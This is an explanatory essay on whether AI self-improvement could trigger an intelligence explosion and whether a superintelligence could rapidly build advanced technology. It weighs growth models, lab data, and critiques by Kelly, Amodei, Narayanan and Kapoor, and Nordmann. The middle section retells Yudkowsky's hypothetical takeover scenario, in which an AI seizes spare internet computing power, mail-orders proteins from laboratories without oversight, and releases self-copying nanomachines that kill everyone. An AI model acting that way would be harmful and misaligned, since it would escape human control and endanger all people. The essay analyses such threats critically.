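The data aren't good enough to separate these cases. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithms improve, measured by the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. One estimate, for the main stage of training, is a factor of 3, while two estimates for the whole process are factors of 3.5 and 10. If research effort triples each year, *r* would be 1, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively.

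When AI takes over research, the sudden rise in research effort can also make progress much faster for a while, even if *r* is below 1 and growth then slows. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which *r* is 0.7 and full automation still produces 3.5 years of progress in its first year, with no additional computing power. The model's other inputs are one author's guesses.

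### Whether experiments need more computers

AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that automation will raise the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Suppose that the number of researchers *L* rises 100-fold while the computing power for experiments *E* stays the same. If the two inputs are equally important at the start, economists might write

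*S* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. At σ = 1, where the formula becomes √(*LE*), it rises tenfold. At σ = ½, it doesn't quite double, and no number of extra researchers could raise it further than that.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one version of their model, σ was about 2.6, which would let automated researchers make up for scarce chips. In another version, which assumed that experiments had to grow along with the largest AI models, σ was close to zero, so the shortage of chips would block the feedback almost completely. The paper that Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others describes these findings as inconclusive.

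Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that researchers could get around a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better and running smaller ones. He also pointed out that algorithms had kept improving even though companies couldn't run many more full-sized experiments than before, because the largest AI models had grown about as fast as companies' computing power. This is a good objection to the claim that progress depends on the number of full-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if computing power stopped growing, because that hasn't happened.

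Cunningham and colleagues point out that many algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones, so such improvements might be of little use without more computing power for training. In an extreme version, capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* further has no effect unless *T* also increases.

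AI may also be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. For example, if a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the next part. Better AI also brings in money for more chips, which could relieve the shortage, but they expect this feedback to be slower.

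Other writers doubt that huge numbers of AI researchers would work well together. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies Allen's complexity brake to today's AI companies and predicts more repeated and wasted work as they add agents and computing power. In the growth model, this would mean a low λ. The author expects large changes within a few years but thinks the trend will be closer to linear than exponential. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after automation.

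The time needed to train and test each new system matters too. If each generation takes six months, the new system can't help with the research until those six months are over. According to the abstract on Hugging Face, *Recursive Criticality* proposes measuring how long this cycle takes and how well improvements carry over to the next system.

### What AI companies have measured

By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial amount of AI research, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also said it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

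These two findings are compatible. If AI took over 26 per cent of the work and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, the project would run only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed in this way, AI would have to take over half the work.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures. Anthropic judged that in April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures the company's increased use of AI in research, but not how much faster the research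 goes.

Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates can be badly wrong: in an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that is no reason to trust people's impressions more.

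In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam looked for signs of acceleration and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that assists with research from a sustained process in which AI does most of the work of improving itself. An AI that improves one component of a system doesn't necessarily make the system better at research in general.

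### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the feedback is to sustaining its own acceleration. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so *r* is 1. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index. The acceleration sustains itself if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort again, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

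Cunningham and colleagues then compared that threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for programmers were doubtful. If AI has made research four times as productive since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 per cent. Seven points would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold, which isn't enough. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true increase may be even smaller.

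This conclusion is fragile, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If they improve tenfold a year, as the highest estimate implies, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, each point has added about 4 per cent, which is too little at either rate of improvement.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, each of those last points would have added about 17 per cent, and the feedback would already have passed the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of each point has probably been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill described these estimates as very loose and as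 a first draft. They found none of the proposed bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Better data could narrow the range. Companies could publish how much they spend on running AI for research, since Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for this. Companies could also run experiments in which some research teams get a more capable model than others, because self-reported gains from a whole year of changes can't show how much a better model contributes.

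Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. In 2025, METR asked whether progress in AI's effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8 per cent. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper that included some tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

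In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, an intelligence explosion might not follow. If λ is smaller than β, each later improvement of the same percentage would take longer than the one before, even if the system could design its successor without human help.

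## Whether superintelligence could quickly build whatever physics allows

Many writers expect that if the feedback does take off and machines become far more intelligent than any person, almost every technology that physics allows will soon follow. They combine Deutsch's claim that only physical law or missing knowledge can stop a technology with the assumption that a superintelligence could get any missing knowledge. It would follow that only physical law could stop a superintelligence from building a technology. If it could also get the knowledge quickly, the other technologies that physics allows would arrive at roughly the same time as the first superintelligence.

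In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom wrote that any technology people could already foresee would probably be "speedily developed by the first superintelligence". His examples included molecular manufacturing, ending ageing, and copying human minds onto computers.

Yudkowsky has described how an AI might quickly gain the means to build advanced technology. In an early version from the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and spends a few more hours learning to design artificial proteins. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories and receives the proteins by courier two days later. When mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny device that follows instructions sent as sound waves and can build more advanced machines. Bostrom retells a version of this story in *Superintelligence*.

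The online post *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes a later version, which ends with "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. They spread around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, much as Drexler offered his factories as a lower bound on future machines. Showing that this route fails would therefore not rule out others.

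The general argument has a gap whatever the route, because Deutsch doesn't say how fast anyone can obtain knowledge. Intelligence alone wouldn't reveal the key to a flawless electronic lock. Engineers also need facts that somebody has to measure because they don't follow from the laws of nature, such as how the atoms are arranged at the tip of a particular microscope needle.

### Thought and experiment

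Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He accepts that people can probably build a machine more intelligent than themselves, perhaps well before 2045. He imagines that one appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day.

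Kelly argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do more experiments, which take days, months or years on living things because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Computer models can run faster than the cell, but researchers still have to test them against real cells. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

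The collider example overstates a good point. In 1964 theorists predicted the particle now called the Higgs boson, and in 2012 physicists at CERN found it with the Large Hadron Collider. The theorists' reasoning was valuable because it showed physicists what to look for and why. But physicists needed the collider to test the prediction, and a superintelligence would have needed it too, or another instrument that could do the same job.

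Yudkowsky thinks people extract far too little from the data they have. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Even if that is true, thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out that it's right. Near the Earth's surface, the differences between Einstein's theory and Newton's are typically of the order of

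*GM*/*Rc*² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius. A webcam that measures the apple's position to one part in a thousand can't distinguish the two theories, however intelligent the viewer is.

A superintelligence could still succeed with far fewer experiments than people need. Suppose that one of a million molecules has some useful property, and that a laboratory can test a thousand molecules a week. Testing them all would take 19 years. If a better theory narrowed the list to 10,000, the laboratory would need ten weeks. A hundred such laboratories working in parallel could also test the original million in ten weeks.

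Neither method helps as much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A project with 50 such experiments, each lasting a week, takes almost a year no matter how many laboratories work on it. To finish sooner, the AI would have to predict some of the results well enough to skip those experiments.

Protein folding is a good test because it is the first problem the AI solves in the Singularity Institute's story. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Little in Kelly's essay suggests that a computer could replace so much laboratory work. But AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, so it also depended on the slow data collection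 he described.

The later stages of the story have not happened. Nobody has designed a set of new proteins that will assemble themselves into a programmable factory, which is much harder than predicting the shape of a natural protein.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined the later version of the scenario. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, and who consulted the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty about the experiments. The post reviews attempts to build diamond by mechanosynthesis and concludes that even a very capable AI would be unlikely to perfect the technology in a short time.

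One reason to agree is that simulation takes a lot of computation. The standard method for calculating how the electrons in a material behave is density functional theory. The computation it requires rises roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so going from 100 atoms to 10,000 multiplies it by about a million. Programs trained to imitate these calculations are much faster, but they reproduce the errors of the approximations they were trained on. A designer relying on them might not discover until the first experiment that two parts stick together.

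titotal stressed in the discussion on LessWrong that the post covers only one proposed method and was never meant to refute worries about AI in general. It is strong evidence against nanotechnology within days. It is weaker evidence about what would happen over decades, because research on mechanosynthesis has been slow partly because so few people work on it, and a superintelligence could put millions of copies of itself to work.

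### What remains when thinking takes no time

A simple calculation shows what is in dispute. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend 80 per cent thinking and 20 per cent on physical tests that must run one after another. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and the tests take as long as before, the project takes

8/*s* + 2 years.

At ten times the speed of human thought, that is 2.8 years. At a hundred times, it is 2.08 years. Even unlimited speed leaves two years. The result depends much more on the share of testing than on how fast the AI thinks:

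| Share of serial testing in a ten-year project | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 80% | 8.2 years | 8.0 years | 8 years |

Kelly would put ageing research near the bottom of the table. Researchers may have to wait decades to find out whether a treatment lets people live to 120, unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

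Yudkowsky would object that we can't infer much about how much testing a superintelligence would need from the share of testing in a human project. People run many tests because they can't predict the results. If the two years of testing consisted of 20 rounds of about five weeks each, and a better theory made all but four rounds unnecessary, the tests would take about five months. The AI could also design faster instruments.

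But researchers also run tests to find problems nobody has thought of, such as the trapped electrons in early transistors. A superintelligence would foresee more of these problems than people do, though nobody knows what proportion, and it probably differs between fields. A chip designer can simulate a new circuit quite reliably before making it, while most drugs that look promising in the laboratory fail in patients.

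### Amodei's compressed century

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to estimate the overall effect in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has the same title as the essay on Kurzweil's ideas. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times faster than a person.

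Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. This applies the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so training more pilots hardly helps if it has run out of planes. He rejects both the view that these geniuses would transform the world within days and the view that they would add very little because data and social factors already limit progress.

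He expects several things to limit what even a superintelligence could do. Cells, animals and machines can only work so fast, and some experiments can't start until others finish. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but accelerators are expensive. Some systems are so chaotic that a superintelligence could predict them only a little further ahead than people can. The laws of physics, human laws and people's habits would also restrict it.

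Amodei thinks intelligence can eventually get around many of these limits. Researchers who have to wait for animal experiments, for example, might develop cell cultures that provide the same information sooner. The laws of physics would stay fixed, but a shortage that delays research in the first year might no longer do so by the tenth.

For biology and medicine, he guesses that AI could achieve in five to ten years what people would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. He argues that a fairly small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that researchers could have made many of them years earlier. One of his examples is CRISPR. Biologists noticed the relevant pieces of bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but nobody turned them into a general tool for editing genes until 2012. More intelligence might have shortened that delay, although biologists also did many experiments in between.

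Compressing a century into a decade requires a tenfold acceleration. By the calculation above, this is possible only if steps that AI can't shorten take up at most a tenth of biologists' present time, even if thinking took no time. Amodei reached his figure by judgement and has no measurement of that share. He also runs a company that sells AI. Even so, his forecast for biology is far slower than the Singularity Institute's two days for the first nanodevice.

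Readers disagreed with Amodei in both directions. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because human imperfections and existing laws and institutions would hold AI back more than Amodei thinks. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls a bottleneck permanent, but a forecast that superintelligence would build nearly everything within days requires ways around all the serious bottlenecks almost at once.

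### Inventing a technology and adopting it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and from adoption, in which people and organisations learn to use those products. They think adoption will take decades, as it did for electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They got the full benefit only after redesigning their buildings and retraining their workers, which took about 40 years.

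Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argue that quick adoption can be shallow, citing a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. The researchers estimated that it was assisting with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to their use in 2026, but they show that a technology can have many users and still assist with little of their work.

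Suppose that after the ten-year project above, the invention takes another 20 years to reach most people who could benefit from it. Unlimited thinking would cut the total from 30 years to 22, only about 1.4 times as fast. Amodei's estimate is mostly about discovery, so he, Narayanan and Kapoor could all be right if AI found treatments in a few years and doctors took decades to adopt them.

Writers on AI disagree about whether it will also speed up adoption. A tool that can explain itself and do a whole job may need less reorganisation than the electric motor did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will and should keep control of important decisions, which limits the speed. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this limit because it doesn't wait for customers or regulators and needs only a few laboratories that will fill its orders. Whether slow adoption offers any protection against such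 an AI depends on how much it could do without permission.

### Designs that still had to be made

AI has already produced designs much faster than people can make or test them. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to try to make. Researchers working independently had already made 736 of the predicted structures.

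The program predicts whether a crystal is stable by comparing its energy with that of competing materials at absolute zero. This comparison doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of the predicted compounds contain scarce radioactive elements, which makes them poor candidates for most products.

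On the same day as the GNoME announcement, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays, while software chooses the next recipe. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt each of GNoME's 380,000 candidates once. A hundred laboratories would need about three years, if recipes for the harder ones exist.

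But in 2024 the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the automated analysis was unreliable and that none of the 41 compounds was new. In about two-thirds of the cases, they thought the program had predicted an orderly arrangement of atoms but the robots had probably made a known material in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The Berkeley team replied that their main aim had been to show that a laboratory could run itself. The robots saved time on mixing and heating, but identifying the products turned out to be the hardest part.

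A similar problem occurred in 2025 with MatterGen, Microsoft's program for designing materials with requested properties. Its developers worked with a laboratory to make one of its designs, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They had requested a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the sample measured 169, which is good for a first attempt. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the sample matched a disordered compound that was first reported in 1972 and was in the program's training data.

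Automated laboratories have had clearer success when the goal was easy to measure. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. In only six rounds of experiments, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost of making a particular protein to 40 per cent below the previous best. This supports the reply to Kelly, because robots ran thousands of experiments at once. But each round took only hours or days, and the AI was improving an established process, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of machine.

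Drugs take longer because developers have to show that they work in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. Insilico says it took about 18 months from starting the search to choosing a drug candidate. The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021, and three years later the company announced the results of a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups were small, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit.

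A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of drugs discovered with AI had passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, the rate was about 40 per cent, close to the usual figure, though only ten drugs had completed it. AI may therefore be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at predicting which molecules will cure a disease. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug discovered with the help of computer simulation, had succeeded in two final-stage trials, so such drugs can get through every stage of testing.

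The Covid vaccines show how much faster testing can be when people want it badly enough. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome. US regulators authorised it 11 months later, so making the design instantaneous would have saved only two days. But companies and governments cut a process that usually takes years to less than one, by overlapping the stages of testing and paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. Moderna also had 30,000 volunteers during an epidemic, so it didn't have to wait long for enough of them to catch the disease, an advantage that a drug for a slow disease wouldn't have.

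### Factories that multiply like organisms

After a new technology passes its tests, somebody still has to mass-produce it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could make this very fast too. First, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots would replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

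The estimate for microscopic machines relies partly on how costs have fallen as industries gained experience, and partly on biology. Organisms are machines that copy themselves, and small ones do it quickly. In good conditions, the number of fruit flies can double in a few days and the number of *E. coli* bacteria in 20 minutes. The first inference, that no law of physics prevents a complex machine from copying itself in 20 minutes, is safe because bacteria already do it.

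As with the ribosome, extending the example to factories is harder. A bacterium makes only more bacteria, from nutrients already dissolved around it. A system of factories would have to mine ore, refine it, and produce everything from motors to computer chips. If it made every part except the chips, it could grow only as fast as its chip supply. The choice of organism also matters a great deal. Elephants, which are closer to the size of industrial machines, take about ten years to double in number, roughly a quarter of a million times as long as bacteria. Neither organism shows how quickly factories could double.

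The doubling times also come from ideal conditions that can't last. A bacterium has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. After two days of doubling every 20 minutes, it would have 2¹⁴⁴ descendants with a combined mass of about 2 × 10²⁸ kilograms, more than 3,000 times the Earth's. Davidson and Hadshar's argument doesn't require growth on that scale, since a few dozen doublings would transform industry. But bacteria usually run out of food long before then, and factories could run short of copper or electricity.

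Construction time may be a more serious limit. Suppose that each factory produces enough equipment for *q* new factories a year, and that each new one takes *L* years to start working. If the number of factories grows as e^(*gt*), the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *q*e^(−*gL*).

If *q* is 2 and new factories start producing immediately, the number of factories doubles every four months. With a two-year delay, it doubles every 14 months. Making the factories ten times as productive, so that *q* is 20, would reduce the doubling time to 13 days without the delay, but only to about six months with it. Chip factories typically take several years to build and bring into full production.

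A superintelligence could shorten the delay by planning better and prefabricating more. Permits and disputes cause some of the delay, and a determined government could remove those. Robot factories could therefore conceivably double every year, which would still be revolutionary, since the world economy now takes over 20 years to double. Doubling in days depends on microscopic machines that nobody has built, so we can't use biology to predict when it might happen.

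### From "if" to "then"

People deciding what to do now about technologies that a superintelligence might one day build could make a mistake that Nordmann (2007) describes in *If and Then*. He thinks that writers on future technology often start with a remote possibility and then wrongly treat it as a certainty. For example, they begin with "if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years" and go on to say that we must now prepare for an age of abundance.

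Nordmann uses ageing research as an example. Withholding a treatment that could make people immortal might be like murder, but some writers conclude from this that anyone who questions the research now is already an accomplice to murder, even if the research is unlikely to succeed. He contrasts such arguments with the debate on climate change, in which people first looked for evidence that the warming trend was real and then asked how to stop it. He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that shouldn't go to incredible futures while present technologies need attention. *Against nanoethics*, a post on Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, applies Nordmann's criticism to molecular nanotechnology.

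Nordmann blames part of the problem on the same blurring of physical and technical possibility that he criticises in nanotechnology research. He also objects to Bostrom's claim that assuming AI is impossible, or will take thousands of years, is "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. In Nordmann's view, Bostrom infers that the two possibilities are equally probable because neither is certain.

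Bostrom's wording is open to that criticism, but he concluded only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. That advice now looks better than Nordmann's description of the prospect as "incredible". Nordmann's own test is whether there is current evidence of a real trend. AI systems that do research now pass it easily, but diamondoid bacteria fail because nobody has yet built even a simple three-dimensional object by mechanosynthesis.

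The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, people should focus on whatever does the most good, and that may include preparing for unlikely disasters. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. It is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is more than

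10⁹/(½ × 10¹⁴) = 1/50,000.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore a danger just because it is unlikely. But to use it, one needs some idea of how likely the disaster is, and knowing that physics permits it isn't enough to estimate that. One also has to know that the precaution would help.

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have some consequence. Such arguments can be sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. The possibility that it's loaded is reason enough not to, even without a probability, because he would gain almost nothing by pulling the trigger.

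Most choices are less one-sided, and people can invent a mere possibility argument against almost anything. Hansson proposes two tests. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. A superintelligence might use nanotechnology to kill everyone, but it might also use it to cure every disease, so the mere possibility of either is no reason to stop AI or hurry it. The second is to ask whether the same effect is just as plausible without the proposed action. For example, enthusiasts say that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but so could biotechnology. Without an outline of how nanotechnology would do this, the possibility supports research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

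A mere possibility argument fails these tests only while nothing more is known. Evidence that harmful nanomachines are easier to build than defences against them, or that a superintelligence would probably want to use them, would be a reason to treat the two outcomes differently. The argument would then depend on that evidence, which critics could examine.

In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020), Hansson answers one of Roache's examples, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, which had led to a lawsuit. Hansson points out that particles from space with at least as much energy have always struck the Earth without destroying it. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has seen one. Its dangers are therefore harder to dismiss than the collider's, and also harder to estimate.

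The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, but insists that writers make clear how much is known. He classes such speculation as exploratory philosophy, separate from applied ethics, which is supposed to guide decisions.

Governments can make some decisions before anyone has that knowledge. In the mail-order scenario, a laboratory makes molecules for a customer without asking what they are for. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already check their orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could require all of them to do so. Screening might do little against a superintelligence that could design something no screener would recognise, but it would make it harder for a person to obtain a known virus, which is a danger whether or not anyone ever builds a nanofactory.
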